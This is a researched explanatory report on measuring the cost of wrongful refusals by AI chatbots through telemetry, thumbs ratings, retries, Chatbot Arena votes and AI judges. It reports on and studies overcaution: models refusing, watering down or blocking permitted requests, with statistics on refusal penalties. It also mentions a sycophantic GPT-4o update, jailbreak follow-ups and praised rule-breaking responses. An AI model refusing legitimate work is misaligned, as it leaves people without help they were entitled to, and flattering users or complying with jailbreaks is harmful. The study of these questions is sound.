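# Production telemetry and user feedback as measures of refusal cost

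## What a wrongful refusal costs and which production signals record it

A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request, whether it comes from an AI model or a filter around the model. A wrongful refusal, or over-refusal, declines a request that the system should have answered under its developer's own rules. Refusal cost is what people lose as a result, and also what they lose when a weaker model answers in place of the one they chose. Before release, developers look for wrongful refusals with offline evaluations, which test the system on a fixed set of prompts without live users. These sets contain only the requests that their makers thought of. After release, developers can use production telemetry, the data that a deployed product records in real use, to see what people ask and how they react to refusals.

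A person cleaning a bathroom asks a chatbot which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, and the chatbot declines because the question contains the words "dangerous gas". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, discusses nearly the same request and imagines 1,000 different people sending it. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find elsewhere, and someone with bad intentions gains little from a list of products to keep apart, so the model should probably answer. The document calls for more hesitation over a demand for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases, because that wording is more plainly a request for something harmful.

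The person in the bathroom loses some time, or gives up and mixes the products anyway. They may also stop trusting the chatbot with such questions and take them to a competitor, so the developer loses business. Anyone else in the flat also had a stake in the answer, though they weren't using the chatbot. Askell and Carlsmith count the information that people go without and the legitimate business tasks left undone as direct costs. They count harm to Anthropic's reputation, and to the case that safety and helpfulness are compatible, as indirect costs.

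### Warranted refusals, classifier blocks and fallbacks

Many refusals are what the developer intended. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a model should follow instructions except where they fall into specific categories that require refusal or "safe completion", roughly an answer that stays within safe limits. For example, models must refuse to help anyone build biological or nuclear weapons. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can add their own restrictions, so a shop's customer-service bot told to discuss only the shop's products is right to decline a homework question. A refusal that no such rule supports is wrongful. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the rules, so some gap between the rules and the models' behavior is to be expected. Because this definition relies on the developer's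 rules, a critic who finds a rule too strict will count more wrongful refusals than the company does.

Partial refusals are harder to spot because they look like ordinary replies in the conversation log. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid over-cautious habits such as giving vague answers, adding needless warnings, and helping with a watered-down version of a task without saying so. A user can lose as much from a watered-down answer as from a flat refusal.

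It also matters whether the model or a safety classifier refused. A model can write a refusal as ordinary text. A safety classifier, a separate automated system that detects prohibited content in requests or responses, can stop the exchange regardless of what the model would have written. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and logged classifier blocks separately from written refusals, because nothing a user says in a later turn can change a block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who use its models through an API, a block arrives as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Blocks are therefore easy to count, but a person or another program has to read the text to count written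 refusals.

Instead of blocking a flagged request, some products send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback or rerouting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how a biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 reroutes requests to Claude Opus 5. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results had been triggering the classifier. These were false positives, harmless content that a classifier flags as harmful. Some were deliberate, because Anthropic has the classifier block a band of very likely harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A deliberate false positive affects someone asking about a blood test the same way a mistaken one does.

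After a fallback, the user still gets an answer but loses the difference in quality between it and the one the first model would have given, which was never produced. The number of affected answers is also easy to miscount. On Anthropic's API, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later turns carry no handoff marker because no model declined them, so an analyst has to check which model served each turn rather than count handoffs.

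A block can also cost money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that a classifier blocks before any output if they fall into one of three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The company says that the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in these categories. A biologist whose harmless request is wrongly blocked still pays for an empty response.

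### Thumbs ratings

Many chat products let users give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rating records whether one person liked one answer, but not why. Someone who was refused help with a weapon has as much reason to click thumbs-down as the person who was refused an answer about cleaning products, so a developer who uses ratings to measure refusal cost counts warranted refusals as costs too. Ratings also leave out the people a warranted refusal protects and the other people in the flat who would have gained from an answer about the chemicals, because they are not in the conversation. Users who close the window in annoyance leave no rating either.

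The same bias appears on Chatbot Arena, a site built for visitors to vote between two models' answers, where refusals do badly. Reinforcement learning makes responses with a high reward more likely and those with a low reward less likely. If a developer uses ratings as the reward, training pushes the model away from both warranted and wrongful refusals.

Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 conversations and refuses 20,000 of them, 5,000 wrongly. If one in 50 refused users clicks thumbs-down, whether or not the refusal was warranted, the developer sees 400 thumbs-down on refusals. About 100 of these come from wrongly refused users, and the developer cannot tell which without reading the conversations. The other 4,900 wrongly refused users do not appear in the ratings. If one in 100 of the 980,000 answered conversations also draws a thumbs-down, for reasons such as bad jokes or broken code,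 that adds 9,800 more, and the 100 from wrongly refused users make up about 1% of the total.

The total number of thumbs-down is also a poor guide to progress. If the developer halves its wrongful refusals, it refuses 2,500 fewer people and the total falls from 400 to 350. The total would also fall to 350 if the developer instead started answering 2,500 requests that it was right to refuse.

### Retries and abandonment

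Logs of what users do after a refusal cover far more people than ratings do, because users don't have to click a rating button. Some users rephrase and try again, and others leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this behaviour to estimate how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. Language models are partly random, so the same model will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer nearly the same prompt. He compared such cases in two public collections of chat logs covering 15 models, checking whether the user sent another message after the first reply. He included only prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because refusals are concentrated among them.

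Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in thirteen pairings of a model with a set of logs. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, he found no distinguishable effect. The drop also varied with the users. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points on general traffic and 2.9 points on a sample enriched with risky prompts.

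Without adjusting for what people asked, Kireyev would have overstated the effect of refusals, because users who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one open model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. After the adjustment, the gap was 3 points and indistinguishable from zero.

Retries are also ambiguous because a user may be trying to get around the refusal or rewording a harmless request. In a sample of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations rich in risky prompts, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, and 17.3% used tactics typical of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 4.6% of messages after an answer. Some of those people were surely asking for something harmless in clearer words. Users may also retry because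 the product suggests it. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists editing the message and trying again among a blocked user's options.

Kireyev's estimates come from sites whose users tend to be enthusiasts and testers. They cover only the rest of the conversation, so they do not show whether a refused person comes back next week, and they pool warranted and wrongful refusals. An older difficulty is that people also leave when they have got exactly what they wanted. *Bsmooth* (2016), a paper on data retrieval, treats this as the central problem with such feedback, since the rate at which people abandon sessions is observable but whether they left out of satisfaction or indifference is not. More messages are not always better either. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), the version of a chat model optimised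 for getting a reply produced the most controversial messages of all the versions tested, possibly because people tend to answer provocation.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour and ratings. Because assignment is random, a difference beyond chance comes from the change, which solves the problem of risky prompts and early leavers. A/B tests are the best tool for many product questions, but they are awkward for refusals. As Kireyev points out, testing a looser refusal policy requires answering, for one group, risky requests that the current policy would refuse. A company that rents a model through an API cannot run the test because it doesn't control the model's refusals, and switching to another provider changes capability, style, speed and price at the same time. Refusals are also rare,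 so detecting a small change in their rate takes a great many conversations.

The larger limit is that an A/B test still compares the same ratings and behaviour, and the same people are missing from both groups. OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when a GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests turned out to be sycophantic, pleasing and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

### Automated analysis of conversations

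A developer can also have a model read conversations and label the refusals, which captures people who never clicked or retried. Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so labelling the invented product's million would cost around $300. Accuracy is harder to achieve. His two automated judges agreed on 89% of the replies that both had labelled. When refusals are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the count. A labeller that mistakes 1% of the 980,000 answered conversations for refusals adds 9,800 false ones, nearly twice the number of real wrongful refusals.

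*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains why a safety classifier is the wrong tool for counting over-refusals. A refusal of a harmless prompt contains nothing dangerous, so Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, correctly labels it "safe" and the over-refusal goes uncounted. In a check on fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma model, the classifier usually reported less over-refusal than a simple search for stock refusal phrases did. Phrase matching, however, catches only refusals in the expected wording. Even with a perfect refusal detector, the developer would still have to work out which 5,000 of the 20,000 refusals in the example were wrong.

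### Shadow deployment and the three rates

Developers can test a classifier more safely with a shadow deployment than with an A/B test. In a shadow deployment, they run the classifier on live traffic and record its decisions without acting on them. Because the classifier blocks nothing, the test doesn't harm users, but it also can't show how they would have reacted to being blocked. It measures the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly.

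Two other rates are easy to confuse with it. The table continues the invented example, assuming that one classifier made all 20,000 refusals and that 16,000 of the million conversations were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 979,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 16,000 | 984,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 20,000 out of 1,000,000 items, a flag rate of 2%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless content that it flags, is 5,000 out of 984,000, or about 0.5%. Of the 20,000 flags, 5,000 are wrong, or 25%. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of about 0.5% even though a quarter of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

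The flag rate and the share of wrong flags can also move in opposite directions. If harmful conversations become ten times rarer, at 1,600 in the million, and the classifier works as well as before, it flags about 1,500 harmful conversations and about 5,070 harmless ones. The flag rate drops to under 0.7%, which looks like an improvement, but the share of wrong flags rises to about 77%.

Developers do not always describe false positives carefully. Anthropic's guide for programmers explains its billing rule by citing "low volumes of false positives" in the billed categories, whereas its help page on the same rule refers to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. A category with little traffic can have a low volume of false positives even if its false-positive rate is high, and neither phrase establishes what share of flags are wrong.

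### Human audits and user reports

To learn that share, people have to read a sample of flagged conversations and sort them. With the invented numbers, a random sample of 200 flags should contain about 50 wrong ones. This audit does not cover refusals that the model writes itself, which no classifier flagged, or measure how much harm each wrong flag caused. Readers don't always agree, either. *ORFuzz* (2025) reports that human judgements of over-refusal were subjective and slow, with participants in its survey taking eight hours on average, and that people often disagreed with the labels "harmless" and "toxic" in existing test sets. Auditors also lack facts that would settle some cases, such as whether a doctor sent a question about maximum medication doses.

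User reports, such as support tickets and forum complaints, can supply those facts, because people who complain usually explain what they were trying to do. Anthropic asks API customers to contact support with the request's ID if they still meet one type of block after rewording the request, which lets staff find the exact event. Reports give a worse count than ratings, because the people who file them tend to be professionals whose work the block interrupted, and hardly anyone contacts support about a refused question on cleaning products. People can also only report what they notice. If a product does not name the model, a user who gets a fluent answer from a weaker one may just conclude that the chatbot is not very good.

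## How Chatbot Arena users vote on refusals

On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous AI models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. If someone asks which cleaning products not to mix, and one model declines while the other explains, the vote records which response that person liked better. A thumbs-down on a refusal doesn't include this comparison, so a developer can't tell from it what the user would have preferred.

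Developers gather similar comparisons in their own products, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, but rarely publish them. The Arena's operators have released large sets of votes, so the site is the best public substitute. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, companies can collect the prompts that the Arena sends to their models, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together account for 62.8% of the Arena's data. Training on that data raised win rates on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena's. A developer that trains its models to win on the Arena therefore also trains them on voters' dislike of refusals.

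Arena voters differ from a product's ordinary users. They choose to visit a site for comparing models, and some type prompts just to see whether a model will refuse. A refusal also matters less to them, because when one model declines, the other's answer is usually on the screen beside it, while a product user sees only the refusal. Votes can therefore show that people prefer an answer to a refusal, but they don't measure how much people lose when they get no answer.

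The Arena probably also understates how often product users encounter refusals, because it accesses commercial models through their APIs. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that the web interfaces of major chatbots consistently apply stricter moderation than the APIs do.

### How Pasch sorted the responses

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, started from 57,477 Arena votes. He kept the roughly 86% in which the user sent a single prompt before voting, because in longer conversations users might have changed their request or tried a jailbreak. That left 49,938 comparisons of two responses each.

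Pasch posted the study in January 2025 and revised it that May, so the votes date from 2024 or earlier. The number of votes matches that of a data set the Arena's operators released in 2024, which covers models from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. That data set includes none of the models in use in late 2026.

Pasch sorted the responses by the reason a model gave for holding back and by whether it still tried to help. Ethical refusals turn down a request on grounds of safety, law or propriety, whether or not they explain why. A bare "I cannot help" in reply to a question about hacking a computer is one example. Technical refusals cite a lack of ability or information, as when a model without live data can't give the current gold price. If a model raised a concern but still answered at least in part, he called the response a disclaimer. One model, for example, warned against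 gambling and then gave the betting formula. A response that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical.

Pasch trained a classifier to sort nearly 100,000 responses, which were too many to read by hand. He searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", found about 6,700 pairs of responses, and labelled both responses in 1,750 of them himself. He also had GPT-4-turbo label the same 3,500 responses, and its labels agreed substantially with his (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). He reread 50 of the disagreements and sided with his own label in 49, though this check was not independent. He then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, and it assigned the right category to 88% of the labelled responses he had held back for testing.

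That 88% comes from pairs chosen for their refusal phrases, so the classifier may have performed differently on the full set, where most responses are ordinary answers. If the hand-labelled pairs are typical of the 6,700, that group contains about 2,300 ethical refusals and 390 ethical disclaimers. The classifier found 2,655 ethical refusals and 1,235 ethical disclaimers in the full set. By this rough check, Pasch's figures for refusals are probably more reliable than his figures for disclaimers.

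### The refusal penalty

| Response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, a little over a fifth of the rate for ordinary answers. Some of those wins came against another model that also didn't give an ordinary answer. Against an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Disclaimers did much better, with ethical ones winning 27% and technical ones 25%. The many ties probably include cases where both models refused.

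Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the machine but can feel judged by an ethical refusal. The votes fit that explanation, but Arena voters do not give reasons, so he could not confirm it.

Pasch also ran a linear regression to estimate the penalty while holding constant which models were competing, how long the responses were and how closely they matched the prompt. The estimated penalty was 37 percentage points for ethical refusals and 21 for technical ones. An answer that wins 36% of the time can't lose 37 points, so the estimate doesn't predict the penalty for a typical answer. His companion study of the same votes, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), did not hold the responding model constant and estimated 32 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that models that refused often also tended to win often when they answered,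 so a refusal could lower their win rate by more.

Kireyev criticises the study for not making a causal adjustment like the one he made for risky prompts in his chat logs. The objection is strongest against the comparison of 8% with 36%, because the refusals were mostly of awkward requests, while the answers were to requests of every kind. It is weaker against the 4% figure, because there both models received the same prompt. Still, it is unknown how the refusing model would have answered, and it might have handled some of those prompts badly.

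The size of the penalty is also weak evidence of whether people leave, and Kireyev's chat logs gave mixed results on that. An Arena voter can strongly prefer the other model's answer to a refusal, yet rephrase the question and continue when a product offers only the refusal.

### Which refusals voters minded less

Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, a large difference given the average of 8%. Pasch also measured how similar in meaning each refusal was to the prompt, as a rough sign of whether the model had engaged with the request or given a stock reply. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher. For technical refusals, the association with similarity was slightly stronger, and length made no clear difference.

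These are correlations, and a long refusal may win because it contains something useful, such as a legal alternative. Experiments have found similar preferences. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), about 480 people rated chatbot responses. They consistently reacted worst to flat refusals. Among the strategies that withheld something, they reacted least negatively to partial compliance. Earlier user studies also found that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives, according to the review in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

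Newer models still refuse on ethical grounds, the style that Arena voters disliked most. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 responses by the reasons models gave for refusing. Most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the person asking.

Votes on refusals also varied with the content of the request. Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's Moderation API, which automatically flags text in categories such as hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activity. Refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43% when the tool flagged the prompt, compared with 7% won and 55% lost when it did not. They won most often on hate speech (17%) and illegal activity (15%), and least often on sexual or violent content (5% each).

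The figures for single categories may be unreliable. Some are based on about 40 refusals. Pasch also reports identical win, loss and tie rates for sexual content and violence, and identical rates for the two categories of illegal activity. This repetition may be a copying error. He adds that attitudes to sexual and violent content vary with culture and age, and that a platform open to children has good reason to be stricter than these voters would like.

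### How many refusals were wrongful

The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were jokes or ambiguous requests, such as questions about cheating in video games. Pasch calls these refusals only "potentially overcautious", and he is right to hedge because the tool checks for a fixed list of categories, while developers have other rules. For example, the tool may not flag a request for a private person's home address, which contains no violence or hate, but a model can be right to refuse it. The tool may also flag a novelist's fight scene for violence even if the developer's rules allow that kind of fiction. Measuring wrongful refusals would require checking each refusal against the rules the model's developer had in place at the time of the vote.

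Pasch's counts suggest that votes barely help identify wrongful refusals. Ethical refusals lost about 1,360 comparisons, and about 1,020 of these (75%) involved unflagged prompts. But 70% of all refused prompts were unflagged, so knowing that a refusal lost its vote raises the chance that its prompt was unflagged by only five percentage points. Even on prompts flagged for illegal activity, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won.

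In the experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants rated how ethically appropriate each chatbot response was. The chatbot's way of responding accounted for about 22% of the variation in their ratings, and the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. If Arena voters also judge refusals with little regard for whether the user meant harm, developers can't use their votes to decide which refusals to remove.

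A developer that counted every lost vote as a refusal cost would include about 340 losses on flagged prompts, even though it would want to refuse many of those prompts again.

Researchers can avoid this problem by grading the prompts before testing any models on them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 biology prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same but raises the risk from benign through borderline to dual-use, meaning that the information could serve both research and weapons. A separate group of 15 clearly dangerous prompts tests whether models refuse when they should. Nine models refused at least 95% of these. Those nine models' refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to the *RefusalBench* leaderboard.

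That spread is too wide to apply a share of wrongful refusals from older Arena votes to a 2026 model. However, *RefusalBench* is an offline evaluation, so it does not measure how often real users ask such questions.

### From votes to market share

A year before his study of chat logs, Kireyev studied Arena votes with Vitorino. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) asks how refusals affect competition between models. They used a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for estimating how much people value each option from the choices they make, assuming they pick the one they value most. Their model covers both whether users send safe or risky prompts and which AI model offers the best response, given that some may refuse.

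The simplest textbook version leaves out the choice of prompt and has only two AI models, A and B. If *a* and *b* are their values to a typical user, then

share of users who choose A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A refusal lowers a model's value. If we assume for simplicity that a refused request is worth nothing to the user, the value of model A is its quality multiplied by the share of requests it answers.

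Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has a quality of 2 and model B a quality of 1. On safe prompts, which neither refuses, A gets 73% of users. On risky prompts, A refuses 60% and B refuses 10%, so their values are 0.8 and 0.9, and A's share drops to just under half. If a regulator makes both follow the same policy, B loses its only advantage, which is refusing less often. A's share of risky prompts then rises to 60% if both refuse 60% of them, or to 71% if both refuse 10%.

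Kireyev and Vitorino found in the Chatbot Arena votes that proprietary models gave better responses and held larger market shares, but refused more. Lower-quality open-source models could compete because they answered risky prompts that the proprietary ones declined. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. Kireyev and Vitorino describe a frontier of policies along which a regulator can increase safety only by accepting more market concentration.

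A user who switches to another model after a wrongful refusal loses about as much as in a fallback, but has to find that model without help. Switching also weakens the case for some justified refusals, since another model may answer the request.

These market shares don't show which product people would subscribe to, because in an Arena comparison the site picks both models and nobody pays. The votes only measure which response people prefer. Also, not every risky prompt is one that a model should refuse, so a strict model that loses users on risky prompts may be losing people with harmless requests, harmful ones, or both.

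### AI judges in place of voters

Collecting votes takes time and money, so developers often ask an AI model to compare responses instead. In his companion study, Pasch tested whether AI judges treat refusals as the voters did. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B the same prompts and pairs of anonymous responses, and asked each to pick the better response or declare a tie.

| | Voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
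|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Technical refusals: won / lost / tied | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, ethical refusals won almost four times as often as they did with human voters. Part of the increase is due to both judge models declaring far fewer ties than people did, which leaves more wins for every kind of response. Under GPT-4o, ties fell by 25 percentage points for technical refusals, and the difference split almost evenly between wins and losses. For ethical refusals, ties fell by 22 points and practically all of the difference went to wins, so GPT-4o was lenient towards ethical refusals in particular.

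Pasch's regressions show the same pattern. An ethical refusal lowered a response's win rate by 32 points with voters, 23 with Llama as the judge and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with voters and with GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Pasch calls the model judges' greater leniency toward ethical refusals a moderation bias. He suspects that it comes from training, because developers train models to prioritize safety and the models then favor it in other models' responses. He had no access to either judge's training, so this remains a hypothesis. He takes no position on whether the voters or the judges are right.

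A developer that replaces users with an AI judge will underestimate how much users dislike refusals. If a new version of a model refused five more prompts in every hundred on ethical grounds and was otherwise unchanged, Pasch's estimates imply that its win rate would fall by about 1.6 points with voters but only 0.6 with GPT-4o, a drop the developer could easily mistake for noise. If the judge's verdicts also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, training will discourage ethical refusals less than it would if the reward came from users' votes. Pasch warns of a loop in which the preferences of existing models shape the next ones. Returning to votes would not solve the problem, though, because voters penalised warranted refusals too.

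GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are old models, and a current judge might behave differently. The training method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-5-mini, a narrower job. Every prompt in this part of the training is already known to be harmless, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether a refusal was justified. It checks whether a response is a refusal and grades how severe it is, from a direct answer to a refusal that blocks even safe related requests. A second model scores helpfulness, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

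## What studies of logged thumbs ratings and follow-up messages found

Chatbot Arena prompts every visitor to judge responses, but users of an ordinary chat product comment on a response only if they choose to, often in their next message. After a chatbot declines a question about bathroom cleaners, the user might write "I'm trying NOT to mix them" or "useless", or rephrase the question. Researchers call such follow-up messages implicit feedback, which includes retries.

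Developers rarely publish thumbs ratings, so outside researchers mostly work from public chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from the Arena's site. WildChat gathered its logs by offering users free access to OpenAI's GPT models. It contains no ratings, so researchers have to infer from a user's next message whether they were pleased.

### Finding feedback in chat logs

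*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts user feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, pointing out an error without saying how to fix it, asking for a clarification that the answer should have included, and praising the answer. One of the researchers read 300 LMSYS conversations, removed those that were offensive or not in English, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Of the 101 cases of feedback, 37 were repeated or rephrased requests and only nine were praise. Removing offensive conversations probably removed many refusals too, since the prompts that models refuse are mostly risky ones.

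Automated detection was much less reliable. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the open model Mixtral search the same conversations, it found 58 of the 101 real cases and wrongly flagged another 76 passages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini and tested it on conversations in which they had labelled every user message after the first. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of its flags were wrong.

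Estimates of how common feedback is also depend on what counts. Liu and colleagues used the same five types and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Some of their conversations came from the earlier study's set, which was selected to contain feedback, but the 34 sampled randomly from WildChat had even more of it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4o check 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found satisfaction in 1.3% of utterances and dissatisfaction in 4.4%. Their labels require some expression of approval or displeasure, so an ordinary clarifying question usually doesn't qualify. GPT-4o also agreed only moderately with human annotators about dissatisfaction (Cohen's kappa of 0.50).

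*WildFeedback* has nine labels for dissatisfaction, and none is for refusals. The closest is "unrealistic expectation", which covers users who do not accept the AI's limitations or alternatives. A user's objection to a wrongful refusal could easily get this label, which implies the user is at fault.

### Refusals and the messages that follow them

Liu and colleagues checked whether refusals explained the negative feedback in the LMSYS and WildChat logs. From each, they sampled 1,000 turns with negative feedback, 1,000 with positive feedback and 1,000 at random, then grouped the model's responses by meaning to find the refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses on LMSYS and under 1% on WildChat, and the share was about the same in all three samples. The researchers concluded that people mostly complain about bad answers.

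Two things may explain the apparent conflict between this and Kireyev's finding that most messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request, which is negative feedback under the five-type scheme. His sample contained many risky prompts, and if most follow-up messages count as feedback anyway, a refusal cannot raise the feedback rate by much.

The comparison also cannot rule out a modest effect. Each LMSYS sample has about 25 refusals, so chance alone could hide a difference of a third between the groups, and GPT-4o-mini's labelling errors would make it even harder to detect. Refused users who left without writing anything cannot appear in either feedback group.

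Reading complaints would therefore be a slow way for a developer to find wrongful refusals. In a product like WildChat, 1,000 complaints would include fewer than ten refusals, and some of those would be warranted.

Liu and colleagues scored users' prompts for toxicity and found that those leading to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. On LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks in which the user encouraged the model to keep going. A developer that rewards praised responses will therefore reward some that break its own rules.

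Rewarding a model for any reply doesn't remove the need to interpret messages either, because a user who retries a refused request has also replied. In the cases where Kireyev found that refusals had no clear effect on whether users wrote again, such a reward would have done little to reduce refusals. But *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* found that some combined signals, such as a long conversation without negative sentiment, produced a chat model that human annotators preferred to the baseline. That model also asked more off-topic questions, possibly because these questions kept conversations going.

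### Training on follow-up messages

In an early study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 responses that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any decent chat data might have improved them.

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test that included Vicuna-7B, a model already trained on chat. They compared KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, with training on new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better.

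| Training on WildChat data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised responses | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers revised to meet users' complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

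Using labels alone had almost no effect on Vicuna's performance on the short questions and made it slightly worse on the hard ones. Using the content of complaints improved performance on the short questions but reduced it on the hard ones. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who developed the five-type scheme, have since defended user feedback. Their 2026 paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argues that the automated judges are at fault.

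Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then tried to fix the answers, with or without a user message pointing out the error. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the message and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with the message and 42.7% without it.

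The researchers then took the cases in which only the repair made with feedback had worked and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the better answer. When Gemini 3 Flash had made the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct one 54.6% of the time, but only 34% of the time when the feedback came from real conversations. The 34% figure is less reliable because the automated check on whether a repair had worked agreed poorly with human annotators on those conversations. Still, a similar bias could explain why a reward model in the 2025 study often preferred answers written without feedback.

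In this experiment, the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down was a message stating only that the answer was wrong. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 3.4 points, compared with 9.3 points for a message explaining the fix. The experiment involved no training and no refusals.

Two methods train on users' messages more directly, and both leave the decision about refusals largely to a model. Shi and colleagues used each response that had annoyed a user as a bad example and had GPT-4 write a good one that met the user's wishes. Since some users want harmful things, they added the instruction "The response should be safe," a precaution they concede is not foolproof. If a user complained about a refusal, GPT-4 would in effect decide whether it had been warranted, guided by that one sentence. Models trained on the resulting pairs improved on three general benchmarks, none of which measures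 refusals. Microsoft's Phi 3, for example, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a second model. They show the model the user's follow-up message and measure how much that changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original response:

score of a token = log(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

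Training makes tokens more likely if their scores are positive and less likely if they are negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.6 in reply to the question about cleaners, but 0.06 when its input also includes the follow-up "I'm trying NOT to mix them". The score for "can't" is then log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to refuse that question.

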